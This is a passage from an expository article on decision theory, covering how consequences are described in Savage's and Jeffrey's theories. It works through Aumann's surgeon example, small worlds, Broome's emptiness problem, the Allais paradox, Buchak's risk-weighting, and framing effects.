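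A walker violates monotonicity if she prefers lemonade to hot chocolate overall, but not on a cold day. With the other postulate, Savage can infer beliefs from bets. If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine, he concludes that she thinks rain is more probable.

Savage defends monotonicity with a similar example. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. He prefers the bathing suit, but would choose the racket if he learned there was no water nearby. Savage replies that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and that owning a bathing suit is not a consequence. He thinks no such reversals will remain if we carry this analysis far enough.

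### A man whose wife may die

The economist Robert Aumann put a harder case to Savage in correspondence, part of which appeared as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of it. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets.

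Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die. If she died, he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, so $100 might have a utility of 100 if she lives and 50 if she dies. A ticket that pays $100 if she lives then adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 to his expected utility, and one that pays $100 if she dies adds 0.5 × 50 = 25. His bets all favour her survival by two to one, and they satisfy every one of Savage's postulates. A decision theorist who infers his probabilities from these bets will therefore conclude that he gives his wife a two-in-three chance of living, rather than one in two.

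Other reactions to her death would also distort his bets. If nothing would matter to him afterwards, he would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if she dies, which under Savage's theory would mean he is certain she will live. If he would become an ascetic who prefers less money to more, he would violate monotonicity, as the walker does.

He might also become more cautious, so that x dollars have a utility of x if she lives but only √x if she dies. Suppose he can bet on her death, which he thinks has a probability of 0.5, or on an event with a probability of 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. When the prize is $100, the first bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less probable event. When the prize is $9, the expected utilities are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on her death. Since his choice depends on the prize,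 no single ranking of the events by probability can explain both bets.

According to Baccelli, Savage answered Aumann in the same way he had handled the picnic example. He took Mr Smith's consequences to be things like "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than sums of money. This description passes Joyce's test, at least as far as the operation is concerned, and it is not strange for Mr Smith to want the $50 less if the operation has failed.

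### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's reply conflicts with another part of his theory. He defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between *constant acts*, each of which produces its consequence in every state. The conflict arises in five steps:

1. Savage's theorem applies only to an agent who ranks every assignment of consequences to states, including a constant act for each consequence.
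2. Each consequence must be worth the same to her in every state.
3. If some feature of the state affects how much she wants a consequence, the description of the consequence must therefore mention that feature.
4. A consequence whose description mentions a feature of the state cannot occur in a state that lacks it.
5. She must therefore rank assignments that contradict themselves, such as one on which she drinks lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

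In the walker's case, most assignments of consequences to states are contradictory once the consequences mention the weather. If the consequences mention only the two drinks, there are four assignments, and all of them make sense. If they also mention the weather, there are four consequences and sixteen assignments, of which only four make sense. Adding mild weather as a third state gives six consequences and 216 assignments, of which eight make sense, and none of those eight is a constant act.

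Critics of Savage have described many such acts. Thoma mentions one that brings her great happiness even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that makes a coin flip determine whether there is a nuclear attack. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu imagine a traveller who arrives at the airport to find his flight cancelled. The constant act for "arrived by plane" would still get him to his destination by plane. Even Savage's cook would have to rank an act that produces a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten. In *Context-dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu call this power to move consequences from state to state "miraculous".

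One reply is that a preference does not require a real opportunity. Decision theorists routinely ask people about hypothetical choices, and a person can say how much she would like a windfall she will never get. Gaifman and Liu accept ordinary hypothetical cases like these, but they object to treating impossibilities as if they were everyday prospects. Their objection seems right where the act is contradictory, since it is hard to see what the walker would be picturing if she tried to imagine hot-weather lemonade in the cold.

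We can also limit the number of these acts by adding no more detail than we need. Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Dreier, which she considers equivalent to Joyce's. Under this rule, we distinguish two consequences only if the agent prefers one to the other in some circumstances. If the walker doesn't care what day of the week it is, "lemonade on a Tuesday" need not appear among her consequences, and she need not rank an act that produces it on a Wednesday. The rule is thus a defense against the objection that detailed descriptions must include everything. But the walker does care about the weather, so the contradictions about lemonade remain.

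Baccelli favours a method from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that avoids contradictory acts. They would ask Mr Smith to rank lotteries with stated probabilities over complete consequences, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". For example, he could compare two lotteries in which the operation has an even chance of success. One pays him $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while the other pays nothing if it succeeds and some larger sum if it fails. If he enjoys money half as much after her death, he will be indifferent when the larger sum is $200. His indifference shows that a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives. This fully explains why his real bets favour success by two to one, so he must think success and failure equally likely.

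Some of these lotteries give the operation a chance of success that differs from Mr Smith's own estimate. No choice he faces can show how he ranks them, so we have to rely on his answers. Baccelli accepts this and concludes that nobody can solve the problem from choices alone. Savage would have been reluctant to agree, since he thought it very important that decisions between acts should, at least in principle, determine a person's preferences. But his own constant acts also fail that standard, because they are contradictory and nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between them.

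Gaifman and Liu instead prove a version of Savage's theorem that needs only two constant acts, one better than the other. To see why two might be enough, suppose that winning £10 and winning nothing are each worth the same to the walker in any weather. Bets with these prizes reveal her probabilities. To value hot-weather lemonade, we hold fixed what she gets if the day is cold. Suppose she is then indifferent between lemonade if it is hot and a 70% chance of £10 if it is hot. On a scale where winning nothing is 0 and winning £10 is 1, hot-weather lemonade has a utility of 0.7, and we have found this without asking her to consider drinking lemonade in the cold.

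The theorem assigns utilities only to *feasible* consequences, those that some act produces in an event to which the agent gives nonzero probability. It also covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Gaifman and Liu consider this a minor limitation, since a person never has to choose among infinitely many options, and for the walker it probably is. But the theorem does not apply to Mr Smith if he describes his consequences fully. Whatever else happens, he cares whether his wife lives, so every complete description has to say whether she does, and no consequence can occur both if she lives and if she dies. He therefore lacks even the two constant acts that the theorem requires.

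### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage did not expect anyone to describe consequences completely. His theory follows the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, the proverb would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every possible state, and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", because no human being could do anything like it, even to plan a picnic or play chess. We have to leave some decisions until they arise, which for Savage means confining our attention to a *small world* in which we can look before we leap.

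A small world ignores some distinctions between states without leaving out any possibilities. Someone concerned only with the one brown egg in a dozen can treat "the brown egg is rotten" as a complete state. If all twelve eggs mattered, that description would cover 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten eggs among the other eleven.

Consequences in a small world are also incomplete. In Savage's example, Jones has to decide whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain enjoyments. But the convertible will be worth more if Jones manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money. Each consequence in the small world is therefore an act with uncertain consequences in the *grand world*,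 which contains everything that matters to him. Savage concludes that a consequence is an idealisation that we can perhaps never approximate well.

He then works out when a small world gives the right numbers. The utility of owning the convertible should be its expected utility in the grand world, and he proves that these averages are correct utilities for any small world that satisfies his postulates. The probabilities can still be wrong. Let g and h be two prizes in the small world, with h the better one, and let B be an event. Jones's bets will suggest that B has the probability

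Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P(B) is its true probability for him, E(h − g) is the average advantage of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is that average if B occurs. The two probabilities agree only if B makes no difference to how much better h is than g.

Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one equally likely. The convertible is worth 3 units more to him than nothing in a sunny summer and 1 unit more in a wet one, so its average utility is 2. A ticket that wins him the convertible if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If he multiplies the average utility by the true probability, he gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, and will wrongly swap the ticket for something worth 1.2. The formula gives a sunny summer a probability of 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, which produces the correct value for the ticket, 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, even though Jones thinks the probability is 0.5. Mr Smith's bets are distorted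 in the same way. Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if its probabilities are correct, and a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies his postulates but its probabilities may not be correct.

According to Thoma, Joyce thinks we should try to solve the grand-world problem, and may use a smaller one to the extent that we are justified in believing it would lead to the same choice. Thoma is more permissive, holding that if the two answers are likely to be close, it may be sensible to solve the smaller problem to save effort, even for someone fairly sure that the answers differ.

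Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that economists have forgotten Savage's restriction of his theory to small worlds. Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with each other. Binmore thinks this consistency is valuable because people reach it by considering every situation that might arise, noticing where their judgements conflict, and revising them until they no longer do. Savage revised his own answers to a pair of choices when Allais pointed out that they were inconsistent. People can finish this process in advance only in a small world. In science or finance, events such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008 have implications they have not explored, and sometimes consequences nobody has thought of, and it may then be rational to think again from the beginning.

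When Savage calls the grand decision ridiculous, he is complaining about the size of the task and doesn't mention revising one's judgements. Binmore takes the idea of revision from a summary by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. But Savage says elsewhere that when he finds his preferences are circular, he has no difficulty in reversing one of them, so Binmore's reading fits Savage's general attitude.

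Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, is more sceptical. He holds that people construct their small worlds, probabilities and preferences while thinking about a decision. On this view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy. It compares the person's problem with a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may be more or less convincing. Binmore accepts the theory's authority within a small world, but Shafer thinks other arguments may be more convincing even there. Savage's own mathematics gives some support to Shafer's caution. Jones can satisfy every postulate within his small world even though the worth of his prize, unlike that of a gambler's, depends on the event he is betting on.

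### Can an act be part of its own consequence?

Someone may care about what she does as well as what it leads to. Suppose an applicant can lie about her qualifications or tell the truth. She has a 0.8 chance of getting the job if she lies and 0.6 if she doesn't. If the only consequences are getting the job, with a utility of 10, and not getting it, with a utility of 0, lying has the higher expected utility, 8 compared with 6. But perhaps she would hate to have lied, and getting the job by lying has a utility of 7, while lying and not getting it has a utility of −3. Lying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5, which is less than 6, so she should tell the truth.

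Savage's definition allows a consequence to include the lie, and Joyce's test requires it to, because the agent would prefer the same job without the lie. Savage also treats two acts as one if they have the same consequence in every state. If lying and being honest would lead to the same results, his theory cannot represent the agent's preference for honesty unless the consequence includes the lie.

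Mentioning the act creates more assignments that nobody could carry out. In one of them, she gets the job by lying if the employer is lenient and gets it honestly if the employer is strict. She would have to decide whether to lie based on a fact she doesn't know when she speaks. Thoma explains that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey went further and defined consequences so that each one entails both an act and a state. Two acts and two states then give four consequences and sixteen assignments, of which only the two original acts are possible. Savage's theorem would require ranking all sixteen, while Jeffrey's own theory does not need the other fourteen. If we describe consequences too finely, we could also excuse almost any pattern of choice by finding some difference between the options.

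### Acts described in words

A policy-maker who is thinking of raising the minimum wage to $15 has in mind a short description of something to bring about, not a complete list of states and consequences. The description leaves open whether businesses will close or replace workers with machines. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) build a theory in which acts are descriptions of this kind. They construct states and consequences from the agent's preferences between described acts, whereas Savage starts with both.

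Bjorndahl and Halpern's basic act is do(φ), which makes the sentence φ true. Agents can also have conditional plans, such as raising the minimum wage if the economy is healthy and otherwise doing nothing. Since φ may be true in many different states, the theory needs a rule for which one the act leads to. Bjorndahl and Halpern borrow one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of sentences about what would happen if something were the case. Among the states where φ is true, a *selection function* picks the one closest to the starting state. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all possible starting states, of the starting state's probability times the utility of the state the act leads to.

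What counts as closest depends on the agent, and her preferences reveal it. Suppose the walker's language has only two basic sentences, "it is hot" and "I drink lemonade", and that at the moment neither is true. Making "I drink lemonade" true could lead to cold-weather or hot-weather lemonade. If she is indifferent between do(I drink lemonade) and do(I drink lemonade and it is cold), the theory counts the cold state as closer, which means that she fills in the missing detail by leaving the weather as it is. (If she liked both kinds of lemonade equally the test would not separate them, but then it would not matter to her choice.)

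Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that an agent with a complete ranking of acts can be represented as maximising expected utility in this way if she satisfies four axioms:

- If two lists of acts would produce the same collection of results in every state, she must consider the lists equally good.
- Making something true when it is already true counts as doing nothing.
- Once we fully specify the starting state, making an ambiguous sentence true is as good as making some more precise version of it true.
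- Closeness is transitive.

Two people with the same utilities and probabilities may still disagree about the minimum wage because they fill in the description differently. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) proves a similar theorem for sequences of acts.

The states that Bjorndahl and Halpern construct in their 2021 proof have two parts, one for how things are after the act and one for how they were before it. Utility depends on both parts, so the value of a result can vary with the agent's starting point. This achieves what Savage wanted from redescription without contradictory acts. If it is cold, for example, do(it is hot and I drink lemonade) would change the weather, which is consistent, although no one can do it. The agent still has to rank such acts, because the proof assumes that she can consider making any complete description true. Bjorndahl and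 Halpern leave open whether a weaker assumption would suffice.

The theory also does not determine what the agent believes. The proof works with any probabilities that are above zero for every starting situation, because the utilities can be adjusted to compensate. In Mr Smith's case, a $100 ticket contributes 50 to his expected utility if it pays on success and 25 if it pays on failure. These figures could come from probabilities of ½ and ½ with utilities of 100 and 50, or from probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓ with a utility of 75 in both cases. Both combinations predict the same bets, so his wife cannot tell from his bets what he thinks of her chances.

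## When two descriptions name the same consequence

Savage answered objections to his theory by describing consequences more fully. Anyone whose preferences look inconsistent can do the same, so unless something limits how finely we may describe consequences, the axioms of expected utility theory rule out no choices. The philosopher John Broome raised this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and called it the emptiness problem.

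In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) retells Broome's example of Maurice, who is planning a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to staying at home, but he also prefers staying at home to Rome. These preferences violate transitivity, which requires him to prefer Rome to staying at home.

Maurice replies that staying at home is not the same thing in both comparisons. Staying at home makes him a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could only have gone to Rome. There are then two consequences, "a when compared with b" (a₁) and "a when compared with c" (a₂). He ranks a₁ below b, b below c and c below a₂, which is an ordinary ranking of four things and no longer a cycle.

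Maurice has a believable explanation, but the cycle would have disappeared without one. The objection generalises the trick:

1. Transitivity applies to consequences only under some description of them.
2. If nothing limits the descriptions, we may split any consequence that enters into two comparisons, so that a different consequence enters into each.
3. In a cycle, every consequence enters into two comparisons, one with something better and one with something worse.
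4. Splitting can therefore remove any cycle, so transitivity forbids no pattern of choice.

Transitivity still applies to the longer ranking. Since Maurice ranks a₂ above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, he has to rank a₂ above mountaineering. But nobody can offer him that choice, because a₂ is staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and here the alternative would be mountaineering. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls a preference practical if a choice between the things it compares is possible. Broome concludes that, without a limit on splitting, rationality does not constrain practical preferences. Thoma adds that if no consequence ever occurs twice, a person's actions cannot reveal a cycle, so nobody could show from her behaviour that she is irrational.

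Broome directs the argument at a position he calls moderate Humeanism. Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational by itself, and holds that people go wrong only when their preferences conflict or depend on a false belief. Broome argues that to stop people from splitting one consequence into two, we have to say that some differences do not justify a preference, and a Humean cannot say this about any difference. She must therefore either accept every pattern of practical preferences or give up Humeanism.

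Banning all splitting would be too strict. Mamou gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two desserts and will eat whichever one is left. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a cycle but are reasonable. "The big apple, leaving my host the small one" differs from "the big apple, leaving my host the orange" in a way that a considerate guest will notice. Steele and Stefánsson report Broome's general view that an option's description should reflect the alternatives if they affect how the agent sees it, and that otherwise its desirability should not vary with them.

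### Where to stop splitting

The economist Mark Machina described a mother with two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. If the only consequences are "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat", they must have the same utility u. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of 0.5u + 0.5u = u, so she should be indifferent between tossing and not tossing. It is also puzzling that she gives Abigail the treat if the coin lands heads, since a moment earlier she preferred tossing a coin to doing that.

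Both puzzles disappear if we include fairness in the descriptions of the consequences. Suppose giving the treat to either child has a utility of 1.2 if a fair toss decided who got it and 1 if the mother just picked. Tossing then has an expected utility of 1.2, and picking has an expected utility of 1. Once the coin has landed heads, giving the treat to Abigail has a utility of 1.2, and a second toss could not improve on this.

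Dreier's rule, which kept the days of the week out of the walker's consequences, also determines when we may split a consequence like this. Broome and Philip Pettit each proposed another rule. All three allow the mother's distinction, but they differ on a second mother who would rather decide the matter with a coin minted in an even year, though she can give no reason for this.

| | Two consequences are distinct if | Fair toss or mother's pick | Even-year or odd-year coin |
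|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other | distinct | the same, if it is irrational to care about the date |
| Pettit | they differ in a quality the agent cares about | distinct | distinct only if the date is such a quality |
| Dreier | the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances | distinct | distinct |

Dreier's rule is the most permissive and the easiest for a Humean to accept, since it does not rule out any particular preference. Mamou reports that Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that mountaineering was the alternative to staying at home. If Maurice had not noticed that his preferences go round in a circle, or had noticed and did not care, Dreier would still count him as irrational. The difficulty is that we have to ask him. We would have to ask the first mother too, because she cannot choose between "Abigail gets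 the treat by a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it because I picked her". A toss that she could make Abigail win would not be fair.

Mamou objects that Dreier's question can be about the wrong consequence. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would always choose mountaineering over staying at home, whatever the alternatives, so she needs to split "Rome" rather than "home". Thoma's statement of Dreier's rule covers Mauricette, because it counts any actual preference between two versions of a consequence. But a person might then have to consider a great many imaginary comparisons to tell whether she was consistent, which Mamou thinks is too much to ask.

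Pettit's rule differs from Dreier's only if caring about a quality is something other than preferring the consequences that have it. Pettit thinks that people want things for their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother. Going has one property he wants and another he wants to avoid, and a list of his preferences between prospects does not show this. Pettit concludes that decision theory must take its list of consequences from our everyday understanding of what moves people. Mamou finds this conclusion unsupported, but it does match how we judge the two mothers. We understand the first as soon as she mentions fairness, and we would want to hear more from the second.

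Broome's rule relies on a theory of which preferences are irrational, and Gustafsson thinks the rule gives the wrong answer in one kind of case. Suppose two lives are so different that a rational person must neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. Preferring either would then be irrational, so Broome's rule treats them as the same consequence. Gustafsson proposes treating two consequences as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them, which keeps the two lives distinct. The two rules agree in everyday cases.

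Gustafsson's rule also lets us test whether Maurice's preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson suggests that a rational person may care about being a coward, but not about what the alternative happened to be. "Home when the alternative is Rome" is therefore the same consequence as "home without being a coward", and someone could offer Maurice a choice between that and mountaineering. (For example, a doctor might have told him to rest, so nobody could think him afraid.) If he would stay at home, his preferences don't form a cycle. If he would still go mountaineering, he has a cycle among three consequences that he can actually choose between, and a trader could take money from him by the usual series of swaps.

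Without such a rule, a person could also escape the money pump by redescribing the last trade. A traveller who is about to pay for a ticket she used to own might say that she minds *having paid for something she could have kept for free*, even though she doesn't mind the payment itself. She can then refuse the trade and keep her cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that she has already lost the chance to keep the ticket for free, and that it is irrational to care about that lost chance for its own sake. He accepts that this is a substantive claim about what people may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory would not make.

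Mamou tries to avoid such claims. He argues that decision theory assumes a description already contains whatever is relevant to the agent, so it need not say which descriptions are legitimate. That question belongs to a separate theory of how people represent their choices, which nobody has yet developed. This saves the moderate Humean from contradiction, but without that theory we can't tell whether Maurice has broken an axiom. *Normative decision theory and reindividuation of the outcomes* (2024) argues that every proposed limit either makes the axioms too permissive or leaves them unjustified. It recommends giving up finer descriptions and accepting that the requirements of rationality are not universal. Sen's guest could then be rational despite making intransitive choices at dinner, while an investor with the same pattern of choices might still be making a mistake.

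### The Allais choices

The limits on splitting also affect how we judge the best-known objection to the weighting rule. It is the pair of choices that Allais described in 1953. Gustafsson gives them with prizes in dollars:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
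| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The first choice is between L₁ and L₂, and the second is between L₃ and L₄. Many people choose L₁ and L₄. They choose L₁ because they don't want to risk a certain million, and L₄ because they will probably win nothing either way, so they try for the larger prize.

These choices violate independence. L₁ and L₂ give the same prize in the last column, and so do L₃ and L₄. If we ignore that column, the two choices are identical. To check this with utilities, let $0 have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of u. L₁ is better than L₂ if u > 0.10 + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10. L₄ is better than L₃ if 0.10 > 0.11u. No value of u satisfies both conditions.

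One repair is to describe "nothing" differently in the two choices. A person who chooses L₂ and wins nothing has *given up a certain million*, and may never forgive herself. In the second choice she had no certain million to give up. If this regret lowers the utility of winning nothing by x, the expected utility of L₂ becomes 0.10 + 0.89u − 0.01x, and L₁ is better if x is greater than 10 − 11u.

The amount of regret needed depends heavily on u. If $1 million has a utility of 0.9, x only has to exceed 0.1. If it has a utility of 0.8, x has to exceed 1.2, which is more than the whole difference between winning nothing and winning $5 million. Some people may dread regret this much, but we can't assume that everyone who makes the usual choices does. Gustafsson also mentions a similar example in which no prize is certain, which the economist Morlat presented a year before Allais published his.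 Anyone who shows the same pattern there needs a different redescription.

Buchak's repair, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps the descriptions and changes the weighting. We start with the utility of the worst consequence, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as. We then add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For three consequences the value of a lottery is

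u(worst) + r(chance of at least the middle one) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of the best) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², possible improvements count for less than their probabilities, so the agent gives more weight to the worse consequences. With utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 for the three prizes, the lotteries have these values:

- L₁: 0.80
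- L₂: 0.99² × 0.8 + 0.10² × 0.2 = 0.786
- L₃: 0.11² × 0.8 = 0.0097
- L₄: 0.10² × 1 = 0.0100

She prefers L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃, which is the usual pattern. Choosing L₂ over L₁, or L₄ over L₃, gives her a 10% chance of the extra 0.2 that $5 million is worth, which adds 0.002 after weighting. It also lowers her chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point. A fall from 100% to 99% subtracts (1 − 0.9801) × 0.8, or about 0.016. A fall from 11% to 10% subtracts only (0.0121 − 0.01) × 0.8, or about 0.0017. Under ordinary expected utility, each fall would subtract 0.008.

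Buchak's theory also changes how we measure utility. In a standard gamble, this agent would be indifferent between $1 million and a chance p of $5 million (and otherwise nothing) when p² = 0.8, so p is about 0.89. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would record her utility for $1 million as 0.89. Using that figure in the weighting rule, they would wrongly predict that she will choose L₂. If Buchak is right about such a person, standard gambles measure how she feels about risk as well as how much she wants the money.

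The two repairs fit different people, and we can often find out which one fits someone by asking her. Someone who says she couldn't live with having thrown away a million has a reason to distinguish the two ways of winning nothing. Pettit's and Dreier's rules allow her to, and so does Broome's, provided it is not irrational to mind having thrown the money away. Someone else may say that she would feel no regret but wants to be sure of getting something. For her the redescription would be false, because she cares about the lottery as a whole and not about any one of its prizes.

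A defender of expected utility could still include the whole lottery in the description of each consequence, as in "nothing, from a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing". But then no consequence would occur in two different lotteries, so no pattern of choices could violate independence, which is the emptiness problem again. Buchak's theory has the advantage here that its defenders can admit that the agent does not maximize expected utility.

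Gustafsson argues that the usual choices are irrational because they expose a person to a money pump, even if she knows in advance what offers she will get. Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her L₃ if a coin lands heads and L₂ if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to exchange L₃ for L₄, or L₂ for L₁, for two small fees. She will accept either offer, since she prefers L₄ to L₃ and L₁ to L₂. She therefore expects to end up with L₄ on heads and L₁ on tails, less two fees. Before the toss, this gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Her original ticket gives her the same chances without the fees. So if the trader offers, before the toss, to take one fee and make no further offers, she will pay, even though she could keep the ticket for free by refusing every offer.

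Buchak's agent is vulnerable to this. Gustafsson cites Buchak among those who reply that the first payment is sensible, because a person can't make her future self refuse the later offers. He agrees that it is sensible, given her preferences, but says he objects to the preferences that put her in this position. The argument also assumes that she should judge each later choice only by what is still possible at that point. Someone who keeps to a plan she made before the toss would refuse all the offers and pay nothing. Gustafsson thinks this would require her to act against her own preferences when the time comes.

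The agent who dreads regret has a better defence. If the coin lands tails and she refuses to exchange L₂ for a certain million (less the fees), she may end up with nothing after giving up a near-certain million. Refusing every offer is therefore not the same to her as never receiving one. She pays the first fee to avoid a temptation that could lead to regret, and she could not have avoided it for free. Gustafsson could answer, as he does with the traveller's ticket, that a lost opportunity is in the past and that it is irrational to mind it for its own sake. But he allows the mother to care about how a child came to get the treat, which is also in the past once the coin has landed. The money pump therefore does not settle whether regret belongs in the description, because whether the pump works depends on the answer.

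### One consequence, two wordings

People can also make the opposite mistake and value a single consequence differently depending on how someone words it. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The standard example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 saw these options:

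- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved.

A second group of 155 saw these:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will die.

A is the same programme as C, and B is the same as D. In the first group 72% chose A, but in the second only 22% chose C.

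No choice of utilities can explain the difference. Briggs treats a consequence as a set of possibilities, and "200 of the 600 are saved" is true in exactly the same possibilities as "400 of the 600 die". A utility function assigns numbers to consequences, not sentences, so it must assign A and C the same number. Buchak's theory can't explain the difference either, because the probabilities are also the same.

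In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people measure results as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. A simple version uses the square root of the number of lives, with a minus sign for losses. Saving 200 lives is worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the sure option is better. Losing 400 lives is worth −√400, or −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so the gamble is better.

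The effect has been replicated, although the original experiment seems to have overstated its size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff, Vianello and colleagues gave the same problem to more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. They found an effect of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in the original.

It is less clear that the participants were all being irrational. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" might likewise mean at least 400. A and C would then be different consequences, and it would be reasonable to prefer A to the gamble but the gamble to C. David Mandel found in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that most people do read the numbers this way, and that the effect vanished when he specified exact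 numbers. In *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), however, Chick, Reyna and Corbin trained participants to fill in the missing numbers correctly and still found strong effects. Misreading probably explains some of the difference between the groups, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that some framing effects are rational even when the person knows that both descriptions name the same consequence. His main example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will *is* murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks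 they can be a reasonable response to a hard choice, because each description brings out considerations that matter and the person can't reduce them to a single perspective.

This is a good account of how a person might deliberate. Someone who thinks of the sacrifice only as obedience has overlooked something, and trying the other description will remind him of it. But both features belong to the same consequence, and a full description would be "following Artemis's will by murdering my daughter". Once Agamemnon sees this, he has only one comparison to make, between that consequence and failing his fleet. If he still ranks the sacrifice above failing the fleet under one description and below it under the other, he has no preference between the two consequences. Gustafsson defines preferring one thing to another as finding it at least as good and *not* finding the other at least as good, so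 nobody can prefer each of two things to the other. Bermúdez has to attach preferences to consequences under a description, but then the weighting rule has no single number to use for the sacrifice, and the choice of description can decide what Agamemnon does.

Bermúdez's argument doesn't extend easily to the disease problem. "Murder" and "obedience" each express a reason that the other word leaves out, and Agamemnon's difficulty is in weighing those reasons. But "200 saved" and "400 die", if both numbers are exact, give the same information about the same people, so a participant who notices this has no reason to treat the programmes differently.

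## Valuing a consequence described only in part

The description "400 people will die" leaves out who dies, how much they suffer and what happens to their families. Any description short enough to write down omits things that matter, so it is true in many possible worlds, some far better than others. "I move abroad" is true both in worlds where the speaker soon makes friends and in worlds where she spends years alone. She may still be able to say how much she wants to move, and Richard Jeffrey worked out what her answer should measure in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

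He proposed that the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Suppose A₁, A₂ and so on are different ways for A to be true, exactly one of which must hold if A does. Then

Des(A) = P(A₁ | A) Des(A₁) + P(A₂ | A) Des(A₂) + …

where P(A₁ | A), the conditional probability of A₁ given A, is P(A₁ and A) divided by P(A).

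This equation covers acts, states and consequences, because Jeffrey treats them all as propositions with a probability and a desirability. Steele and Stefánsson explain that an act is a proposition the agent can make true. The cases A₁ and A₂ don't have to be final results. We can divide each of them further and value it in the same way, so Jeffrey does not need to distinguish utility from expected utility.

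Suppose someone is considering a job abroad, and cares only about whether she will make friends there and whether the job will pay well.

| If she moves abroad | Probability | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, good pay | 0.45 | 90 | 40.5 |
| Friends, poor pay | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Lonely, good pay | 0.15 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Lonely, poor pay | 0.25 | 14 | 3.5 |

The products add up to 56, which is the desirability of moving abroad. If staying at home has a desirability of 53, she should move.

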